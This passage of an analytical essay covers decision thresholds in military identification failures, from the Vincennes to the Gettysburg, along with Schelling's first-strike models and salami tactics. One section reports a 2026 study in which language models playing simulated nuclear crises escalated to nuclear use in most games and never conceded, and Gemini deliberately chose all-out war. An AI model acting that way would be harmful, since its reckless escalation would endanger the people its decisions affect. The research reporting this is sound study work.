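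A little over a year later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares what officials first announced with the findings of the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

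| | First official account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the civilian air corridor | Inside it |

The instruments on the Vincennes were working, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew misinterpreted data from Aegis, the ship's combined radar and weapons system, and concluded that the airliner was flying at fighter speed and descending towards them. Both errors made the airliner look more dangerous, whereas random misreadings would sometimes have made it look safer.

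Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, attributes the errors partly to stress and to "scenario fulfillment". One operator had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, and he reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s. Others then unconsciously fitted what they saw to the attack they were expecting. They had some reason to expect one, since they were already in a battle and knew that Iran had based F-14s at Bandar Abbas.

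Reports distorted in this way can seem to confirm one another, like the captain's correlated tests. If 1% of such aircraft are hostile, three independent reports, each as informative as a flag from the captain's radar, would raise the probability of hostility to 60%. Three reports that all come from one operator's belief that the aircraft is an F-14 would raise it to only 5%.

The crew also radioed warnings and got no answer. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, so its failure to answer them was not evidence of hostility. Those on the civilian distress frequency did not make clear which aircraft the crew was addressing.

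The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He may also have had a low threshold for firing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it. A captain who requires proof that an aircraft is harmless will fire on much weaker evidence of a threat than one who requires proof that it is hostile.

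Whether the threshold was too low depends on the harm each error would do. Suppose that only deaths count, and that an attack would have killed 37 sailors, as many as died on the Stark. If the aircraft was either an attacker or an airliner with 290 people aboard, firing was justified only if the probability that it was an attacker exceeded 290/(290 + 37), or 89%. If an attack would have killed the whole crew, about 350 people, the threshold falls to 45%. The crew may have given more weight to their own lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* describes a crew who "weren't about to take chances" with their ship's safety.

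The crew of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, identified the same aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. They were not fighting gunboats, so they had less reason to expect an attack and more attention to spare. Their judgment shows that the evidence was enough to tell this airliner from a fighter. The worst failure aboard the Vincennes was misreading that evidence, and a captain with a higher threshold for firing might still have fired if officers had told him that an F-14 was diving towards his ship.

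### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which fire guided missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly jets. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between these two incidents, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot attacked the battery's radar.

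The British Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado and concluded that the aircraft's IFF had failed, and that the Patriot crew were inexperienced, relied heavily on their technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the jet (quoted in The Register, 2004). The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The ministry found that the computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, when they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

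The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that Patriot batteries observed friendly aircraft so often that even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. About 60 batteries were watching, so they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

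Patriot shot down two friendly jets in 41,000 sorties, a false-alarm rate of about one in 20,000. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculates that these incidents made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, so the positive predictive value of a decision to fire was about 82%. The 18% is consistent with two friendly jets out of 11 targets, the other nine being Iraqi missiles that the system apparently shot down, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) counts three friendly targets in 12 uses, probably including the fighter that was tracked but not hit.

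The physicist Theodore Postol thought the low base rate of enemy aircraft should have prevented the shootdowns. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that there was never a reason to fire at an airplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. This argument works once a crew knows its target is an airplane, but the Patriot crews thought they were firing at missiles, which Iraq was launching. A television reporter travelling with a battery said its screens showed friendly aircraft as incoming ballistic missiles and also showed missiles that did not exist.

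Training may have made Patriot crews less likely to notice a misidentified aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. SpaceNews reported that the board concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board also found the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

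The figures do not show that the crews' threshold was too low. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. If another missile would have killed as many, and a mistaken shot would kill the two people aboard a Tornado, a crew counting only deaths should fire when the probability that the target is a missile exceeds 2/(2 + 28), or about 7%. The average probability across the crews' engagements was far higher. A higher threshold might have saved the jets but let some missiles through. Better identification could have saved the jets without that risk.

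### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Minutes after Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iranian forces expected the United States to retaliate with cruise missiles, but the authorities had kept the airport open.

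Iran's civil aviation authority found in its final report, published in March 2021, that the unit's crew had moved their mobile missile launcher and failed to realign its radar with north. The error of more than 100 degrees made the airliner, which was climbing away from the airport, seem to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the coordination centre. He then fired without the required permission, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. He fired a second missile about half a minute later.

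The radar's misalignment caused the same error in every reading, so watching for longer might only have made the operator surer that the aircraft was approaching. Someone who was not relying on that radar, such as an air traffic controller, could have told him that an airliner had just taken off. He was required to get permission before firing, which would have given others a chance to correct him if he had waited for an answer.

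The operator also seems to have used the wrong base rate. Even when an attack is expected, an aircraft is much more likely to be an airliner near a busy airport than elsewhere. Several airliners had already left the same airport that morning, and no American cruise missile arrived. He could not have known that none would, and it was reasonable to expect an attack.

This account comes from the government whose forces fired the missiles. Because many of the victims were Canadian citizens or residents, a Canadian government team also examined the case. It found no evidence that the shootdown was planned, but faulted Iranian officials for not protecting civilian flights and not fully explaining their decisions. Iran's findings are therefore better evidence of how the operator misidentified the aircraft than of what his superiors knew.

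### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, because its crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it, and a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

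The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, posed a real missile threat and had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Around the time of the incident, the carrier's strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Earlier attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide (Fortune, 2024).

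Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the Navy's 152-page investigation. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed for about three hours. The Houthis responded to American air strikes sooner than expected, and the Navy reassigned some strike jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. Later that night, his crew came to believe all friendly aircraft had landed. When the two jets approached, the crew's system labelled them "unknown" instead of "friendly".

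The ship's IFF had also been failing, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its strike group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's air strikes. The investigators blamed the error partly on "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

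A false belief about whether equipment works can matter more than the threshold. Suppose an unknown contact has a 1% chance of being a cruise missile before anyone checks for a transponder reply. If IFF works, 99% of friendly jets reply and missiles never do, so silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100 and raises the probability to about 50%. If IFF fails half the time, silence only about doubles the odds, and the probability is about 2%.

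If a cruise missile would kill 37 people, as the attack on the Stark did, and a mistake would kill two aviators, a crew counting only deaths should fire when the probability that the contact is a missile exceeds 2/(2 + 37), or about 5%. A crew using this threshold would fire if it thought IFF was working and hold fire if it knew about the fault. The correct threshold is probably higher than 5%, because the strike group might have stopped a missile later. But it is much lower than the 89% calculated for Flight 655, because an airliner carries many more people.

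The investigators thought the crew could have identified the jets. They concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. After someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), similarly emphasises insufficient joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group.

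Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), Task & Purpose and The Washington Times (2025) quote the investigators as calling the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The War Zone quotes them as saying "neither responsible nor prudent", but the first version is more likely to be correct because three outlets agree on it. The investigators added that others could have prevented the decision. They also judged it wrong given the "totality of information" available to the captain. Their criticism is more about how he and his crew used their evidence than about how much evidence they required.

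### Three American jets over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran. All six people aboard ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the statement from the US military command for the region, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It does not say what kind of weapon the Kuwaitis used.

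In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, unnamed people familiar with the incident say that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible for the shootdown. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). More than three months later, Binnie (2026) wrote in *Iran conflict 2026* that the claim about a single fighter was still uncorroborated.

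Binnie also reports that three Iranian pilots, their faces hidden, claimed on state television that they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait. They said the confusion led a Kuwaiti pilot to shoot down the F-15Es. CENTCOM did mention attacks by Iranian aircraft, but the pilots dated their raid to the second day of the war, and the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third day.

Neither government has published an investigation that explains the error. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses, which confirms the friendly fire but does not explain it. A former US fighter pilot interviewed by Air & Space Forces Magazine found the incident perplexing. He said that a pilot should first check an unknown aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply,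 identify it by sight. He added that a pilot should not attack an aircraft, even one with its transponder off, unless it shows hostile intent.

The Kuwaitis may have been thinking of a threat missed the day before, when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar never detected the drone, according to an Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The drone struck about 20 minutes after a loudspeaker announced the "all clear" and soldiers took off their helmets.

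### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the crew thought it saw | What misled the crew | Why it expected an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A fighter | Misread instruments and a transponder code from another aircraft | Battle with gunboats and the attack on the Stark |
| Patriot, 2003 | Incoming missiles | Failed identification and overly broad computer criteria | Iraqi missile launches |
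| Flight 752, 2020 | A cruise missile | A misaligned radar | Likely American retaliation |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missiles | Failed identification and a belief that friendly jets had landed | Houthi attacks that night |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Iranian attacks, including a deadly drone strike the day before |

In the four cases with published findings, poor evidence is the best-supported cause. The crews' equipment, or the way they read it, distinguished hostile aircraft from harmless ones less well than they thought. Overestimating the evidence makes the problem worse, because a crew that knows its IFF is broken can give less weight to a missing reply or ask another ship to check.

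Wrong base rates probably also contributed. The crews knew that attacks were common in the area, but they needed to know how common attackers were among aircraft like the one in front of them. Few aircraft that climb out of a civilian airport or line up to land on an American carrier are hostile, even during a war. The Gettysburg's crew could not use this fact because they thought the carrier's aircraft had already landed. The designers of Patriot's computer criteria had made a similar mistake by allowing for missiles that Iraq was not known to have.

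The evidence that crews had low thresholds for firing is mostly indirect. Crowe's remark about the Vincennes suggests a low threshold, and Iran's operator fired without the permission he needed. Short deadlines may also have led crews to require less evidence, as they should when waiting is dangerous. But a crew that wrongly concludes an attack is almost certain will fire even if its threshold is high.

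Recent attacks may also have lowered thresholds, but a lower threshold does not prevent every kind of miss. The Stark's crew knew about the Iraqi jet and could have acted sooner. At Port Shuaiba, being willing to fire on weak evidence would not have helped, because the defenders had not detected the drone. An undetected attack is still a reason to expect more attacks, but the remedy is better detection.

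### Why shootdowns cannot show that thresholds were too low

Even a crew with the best possible threshold would sometimes shoot down harmless aircraft. In the earlier example with three responses, the imaginary captain should fire when the probability of hostility exceeds 96%. Suppose the captain's sensitivity is 5 and a million aircraft approach, 1% of them hostile. The captain would fire on about 8,260 hostile aircraft and shoot down about 24 harmless ones.

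Suppose a reckless captain fires whenever hostility seems more likely than not. Given the same sensitivity and base rate, this captain would shoot down 24 harmless aircraft among only about 77,000. An investigator who had only the 24 accident reports could not tell which captain was responsible. The investigator would also need to know how many harmless aircraft each captain had let pass and how many hostile ones each had hit or missed.

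Records of correct decisions are harder to find. When a crew correctly holds fire, there is no wreckage to investigate, and when it correctly shoots down an attacker, the only record may be one line in a military statement. The judgment of the Sides's crew became widely known because the Vincennes fired. The Gettysburg crew's decision not to fire at the third jet became known because of what had happened to the other two. The Register quotes a witness who was with a Patriot crew in 2003 when a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" If he saved a friendly aircraft, that aircraft would not appear in an official count of shootdowns.

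Investigators also examine misses, as they did with the Stark and Port Shuaiba, but comparing the number of misses with the number of shootdowns does not reveal the threshold either. A crew that sees few hostile aircraft will have few misses even if it is very reluctant to fire. The Patriot figures are more useful than most because they include the number of friendly sorties and missile engagements, but they do not show how strong the evidence was in each case. They therefore cannot show how much was just enough for a crew to fire.

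Parts of the record are also withheld from the public. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy redacted much of its Gettysburg investigation. Rhein-Zeitung's *Spangdahlem* (2026) reports that the US Air Force usually does not publish its safety investigations, and that its lawyers' website, which used to carry occasional extracts from accident reports, has had no new ones since January 2025.

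Investigators also know how each case ended. The airliner's steady climb is an obvious clue to someone who knows it was an airliner, but the crew saw it among many other signals during a battle. To judge a threshold fairly, an investigator would have to show people who did not know the outcomes the same evidence, mixed with evidence from cases in which the aircraft was hostile.

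## When both sides fear being attacked first

The captain could estimate the base rate of hostile aircraft but had no influence on it, whereas two armed sides that fear each other each affect how likely the other is to attack. If both would rather strike first than be struck, a side that lowers its threshold for striking becomes more dangerous to its opponent, which then has a reason to lower its own.

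The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war like this. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied the idea that small initial chances of attack grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side's fear adds to the other's. Schelling (1980), a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates this with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, and the homeowner may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so.

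### When fear does not feed on itself

In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, simultaneous attack is worth 0, and being attacked while holding back is worth −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through irrationality or an accident, and both sides know both chances. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 0.5 less than peace, and holding back against an attacker yields 0.5 less than attacking. Under the threshold formula, each side should therefore strike if the chance of being attacked exceeds 50%.

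Fear of being attacked either leaves each side's original chance of attacking unchanged or makes war certain. If both chances are 20%, neither side should attack out of fear. Each can see this about the other, so the chances stay at 20%. If one side's chance is 80%, the other should attack preemptively, which means attacking first because it expects to be attacked. The first side can foresee this and should attack too.

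This result requires both sides to know the chances and to choose peace whenever they can see that it is best for both. Schelling found that fear can build up gradually under other assumptions. A homeowner becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more afraid. This frightens the burglar, whose fear then makes the homeowner more afraid. A government that decides by vote can behave similarly even if all its members are calm. The members have different thresholds for going to war, so more of them vote for it as the danger rises, and chance absences can decide a close vote.

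### A game with a tipping point

Fear can also build up gradually between two calm, rational sides if neither knows the other's threshold. In the following game, each side either strikes or holds. If the other side strikes, holding costs d more than striking would. If the other side holds, striking costs c more than holding would. Each side knows only its own c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If q is the chance that the other side strikes, a side should strike when

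q × d > (1 − q) × c.

This is the captain's rule, with d as the loss from a miss and c as the loss from a false alarm, except that q now depends on how the other side applies the same rule.

Suppose 5% of sides strike regardless of what they expect the other side to do. If d is 0.5, a side facing a 5% chance of being struck will also strike if its c is below about 0.026. Another 2.5% of all sides meet that condition, so the chance of being struck rises to 7.5%, which leads a few more to strike. The table follows this reasoning.

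| Round of reasoning | Share that strikes, d = 0.5 | Share that strikes, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 9% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 13% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 16% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 23% |
| 8 | 10.6% | 45% |
| 9 | 10.6% | 67% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |

With d at 0.5, each round adds fewer sides than the last, and the share that strikes settles at about 11%. This is an equilibrium, because a side that expects 11% to strike has no reason to change its own decision. With d at 0.8, the additions eventually start growing, and by the tenth round everyone strikes. Both cases start with the same 5% of aggressors and the same spread of c.

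The change between them is abrupt:

| Cost of being struck first (d) | Share that strikes in the least violent equilibrium | Expected share above which everyone ends up striking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 33% |
| 0.63 | 19% | 26% |
| 0.64 or more | 100% | — |

The last column matters because everyone striking is an equilibrium at every value of d in the table. If d is 0.5 and both sides start out expecting more than 47% to strike, the same rounds of reasoning lead up to 100% instead of down to 11%. An observer who knew the exact costs still couldn't predict the outcome without knowing what each side expected.

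If a share a of sides strikes regardless, the tipping point is

d = (1 − √a) / (1 + √a).

If 5% of sides are aggressors, restraint can survive only up to a d of about 0.63, and if 1% are, up to about 0.82. At a d of 0.8, restraint can survive only if aggressors make up less than about 1.2% of sides. Lowering d, for example with forces that could survive a first strike, makes restraint easier to sustain, as does removing aggressors.

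### Warning systems that alarm each other

Schelling also derives a multiplier from the two errors of signal detection. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and he assumed that a false alarm would provoke a real attack. A side that becomes more afraid of attack will usually respond on less evidence. It then has more false alarms, so it becomes more dangerous to the other side, which adjusts its own system in turn.

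The earlier formula for the criterion shows how large this effect might be. Suppose each side has a 1% chance of attacking deliberately, and a miss is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm. Each side repeatedly resets its criterion to the best one for the other's current chance of attacking. With a sensitivity of 3, the process stops when each side has about a 6% chance of attacking, mostly through false alarms. With a sensitivity of 2, it stops at about 82%. Poorer evidence led the captain, who faced a fixed base rate, to make more errors, but here it also makes the opponent more likely to attack.

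Each side chooses the best criterion for itself but ignores the harm its false alarms do by frightening the other. Both would do better if both demanded more evidence. Schelling calculated that if the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical warning systems, the best agreement may be to have none. That agreement fails if a surprise attack is so rewarding that having no warning system would invite one. An agreement to keep the systems but demand more evidence is hard to enforce, because each side can see the other's radar stations but not its instructions about how long to wait before responding.

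Schelling also found exceptions to the spiral. If the opponent's warning system becomes more sensitive, it will produce more false alarms, but the opponent will also be harder to surprise. Attacking the opponent by mistake then brings less advantage, which can be a reason to demand more evidence before attacking.

### Arms races between states that want peace

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, applied similar reasoning to two governments deciding whether to build new weapons. Building costs a state c, which only that state knows. Having no new weapons when the opponent has them costs d, and being the only one to have them brings a gain of µ. If p is the chance that the opponent builds, a state should build when

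c < p × d + (1 − p) × µ.

States whose cost is below µ build regardless of what the other state does. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under certain conditions, every state must build in equilibrium even if such states are extremely rare. The crucial condition is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of states whose cost is below c. Building is then worthwhile for a state with any given cost if all the states with lower costs build.

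If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with d at 1.2 and µ at 0.01, only 1% of states would build regardless of what the other side does. But states with slightly higher costs then build too, because they might face one of that 1%, and after 18 rounds of this reasoning every state builds. If low costs are rarer, the process can stop almost at once. For example, when the share of states with a cost below c is c² and µ is 0.1, 1% of states still build regardless, but there is an equilibrium in which only 1.3% build.

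A few committed aggressors therefore don't always destroy restraint. Their effect depends on how many states are only slightly more reluctant to build than they are. The theorem also requires that every state would want to build if it were certain that its opponent would, that the two states' costs are independent, and that each state is uncertain about the other's cost. If everyone knows one state's cost, and that cost isn't unusually low, restraint is possible again.

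#### The security dilemma and reassurance

The underlying problem, which political scientists call the security dilemma, is that weapons a state acquires for defence make other states feel less safe. Robert Jervis analysed it in 1978 with a game in which both states like mutual restraint best but would arm if they expected the other to. Baliga and Sjöström report that he attributed the resulting spiral partly to leaders who do not understand it. In their own model, governments reason perfectly and still arm, so understanding the spiral may not be enough to prevent it.

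They contrast it with a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, which has only "greedy" states that want war and "security seekers" that want peace. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm, because there are no moderately reluctant states through which fear could spread. Kydd also considered how a state's early weapons decisions can reveal which kind it is. A state could reassure an opponent by arming less than a greedy state would.

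Baliga and Sjöström found that even messages that require no sacrifice to send can help states avoid arming. This is surprising, because every state wants its opponent to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. In their equilibrium, the many states that are reluctant to arm call themselves doves, but so do the most aggressive states. Moderately aggressive states call themselves hawks, because they care most about matching what the opponent does. Two self-declared hawks can safely refrain from arming, since neither is the kind that arms regardless. If one state calls itself a hawk and the other a dove, both arm. If both call themselves doves, the reluctant ones refrain and accept a small risk that the other is an aggressive state posing as a dove.

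Talk makes an arms race very unlikely if few enough states would arm regardless of what their opponent does. It would not help if the danger came from faulty warning systems, or if striking first were so profitable that most states would attack a peaceful opponent.

### When more weapons make peace less stable

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, separate predatory motives for attack, which come from what an attacker can gain, from preemptive ones, which come from fear. In their model, more weapons always help deter attack if both sides have the same information. If the sides assess their situation differently, more weapons can make peace easier or harder to sustain, and unequal strength can help keep the peace.

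The first-strike game suggests one reason weapons can have opposite effects. More weapons may raise c, because a peaceful victim can hit back harder, but they may also raise d, because being struck first becomes more destructive. Doubling both leaves each side's threshold unchanged, but restraint collapses if only d rises, from 0.5 to 0.8.

Fear of attack doesn't always encourage attack. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other only if the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, a side that expects its opponent to be aggressive has more reason to back down, just as most drivers would swerve if they expected an oncoming driver to stay in the middle of the road. A model of mutual fear would predict such cases wrongly, and lowering the threshold for attack would be the wrong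 response.

### Separating fear from the desire to win

A person who strikes first may be afraid or may want to win. An experimenter can isolate fear by making a strike unprofitable unless it prevents an attack, and varying whether the other person can attack. The psychologists Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi did this in 2013 with a game in which pressing a button cost the presser a little money, cost the other player much more and disabled the other player's button. People pressed more often when the other player also had a button than when only they had one, which is good evidence of fear.

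In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 two-player games as leaders of imaginary rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action and announced an intention. Each then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that the escalation was unintended.

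At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something to its opponent. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The First Strike Fear scenario bears directly on Schelling's problem. In it, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war against GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn, the only time any model did so deliberately. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war in this scenario, but only because an accident escalated its final nuclear warning. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for preparations to strike first, and chose to de-escalate.

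These games do not isolate the effect of fear. Payne's rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, in proportion to the gap, so even a model with no fear of attack had a reason to escalate. One side in each game was also assigned the role of aggressor. First Strike Fear had a deadline too, and deadlines coincided with large changes in behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them.

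The models' predictions offer some evidence about their motives, because Payne recorded what each model expected separately from what it did.

| Model | Average error in predicting the opponent's escalation | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it made strategic nuclear threats or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43 points too low | 64% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 points too high | 86% | 64% |
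| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 points too high | 79% | 29% |

Claude used nuclear weapons and made strategic threats more often than Gemini, although Claude's predictions were almost unbiased on average. If exaggerated fear were the main cause of escalation, Gemini should have escalated most often. Claude frequently explained its choices by citing its credibility or an opportunity to gain ground. Those explanations may not reveal what produced its choices, but together with its predictions they suggest that it was mostly not overestimating its opponents' hostility. Accurate predictions can still cause fear, and a model that correctly expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

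The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers only three models, and the distances between points on the escalation scale are arbitrary. The models saw descriptions of the options without the numbers, so an error of 55 points may mean much more at one level than at another. Payne considers 21 games too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings, and he expects newer models to behave differently.

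Some games between copies of the same model resemble the two equilibria of the first-strike game. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished on the seventh. But GPT-5.2's scenario was about an alliance and Claude's was about a rising power challenging a declining one, so the contrast could come from the scenarios, the models' expectations of each other, or how much each model valued winning. Running the same scenario with and without the opponent's ability to strike first would show how much of the escalation came from fear.

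## Exploiting a threshold that others know

In the first-strike game, neither side knew how readily the other would strike. An opponent who knows the judge's threshold can exploit it in two opposite ways. The opponent can do harm in steps that each fall short of the threshold, or can trigger it so that the judge attacks someone harmless, wastes its responses or stops believing warnings. Anyone who knows an AI system's thresholds could exploit them in the same ways.

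### Taking a little at a time

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compares the first strategy to the behavior of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and dips his feet, then stands up, wades, and goes a little deeper. No single step seems worth a quarrel to his parents, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

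The usual name for this is salami tactics. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the term goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have cut off his rivals' parties like slices of salami. Political scientists call each slice a fait accompli, a change that one side makes without the other's consent. The other side must then accept the change or risk a conflict by trying to reverse it.

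The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, as The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports. He found that states were about nine times as likely to gain territory this way as by threats. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, but now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*. These counts don't show how often threats of retaliation work, because they leave out the seizures that threats prevented.

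#### The American annexation of Florida

*Salami Tactics* uses the American annexation of Spanish Florida as one of its two main cases. In September 1810, American settlers captured the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge and declared independence. President James Madison annexed the area a month later, claiming that the United States had already bought it from France as part of Louisiana. In 1812 his agent George Mathews helped a band of settlers take Amelia Island, on the Atlantic coast. Madison disavowed Mathews, but American troops stayed for another year. In 1813 an American force took Mobile without a fight. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, pursuing Seminole fighters across the border, captured the Spanish posts at St. Marks and Pensacola. President James Monroe returned the posts and said that Jackson had taken them without orders. The next year Spain agreed to cede all of Florida.

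Schelling describes how a state can test a commitment by trespassing and then, if it meets resistance, pretend that the trespass was accidental or unauthorised. Whether or not the two presidents were sincere, their disavowals gave Spain a reason not to fight.

Spain had little chance of winning anyway, because it was fighting the French at home until 1814 and rebels across its American empire for years afterwards. *Salami Tactics* lists five conditions that make the tactic attractive, and one is that retaliation would be a heavy burden for the victim. The others are that the seizure takes few resources, is hard to reverse and is likely to lead to further gains, and that the victim does not greatly fear losing more.

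#### Why the victim may respond too late

On this account, a victim should retaliate when doing so costs less than the present and future losses it would prevent. Suppose a territory consists of 20 slices, each worth 1 unit. Retaliation costs 10 units, recovers the latest slice and protects those not yet taken. A victim that weighs each slice separately against the cost of retaliating will never retaliate and will lose all 20.

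A victim that looks ahead should retaliate over the first slice if it sees more than a 47% chance that the rival will go on to take everything. The required probability rises to 60% at the fifth slice and 90% at the tenth, because less remains to protect. From the eleventh slice on, retaliation is never worthwhile, even if the victim is certain that the rival will take everything. The victim may therefore not become convinced until it no longer has a good reason to retaliate.

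### Adding up weak evidence

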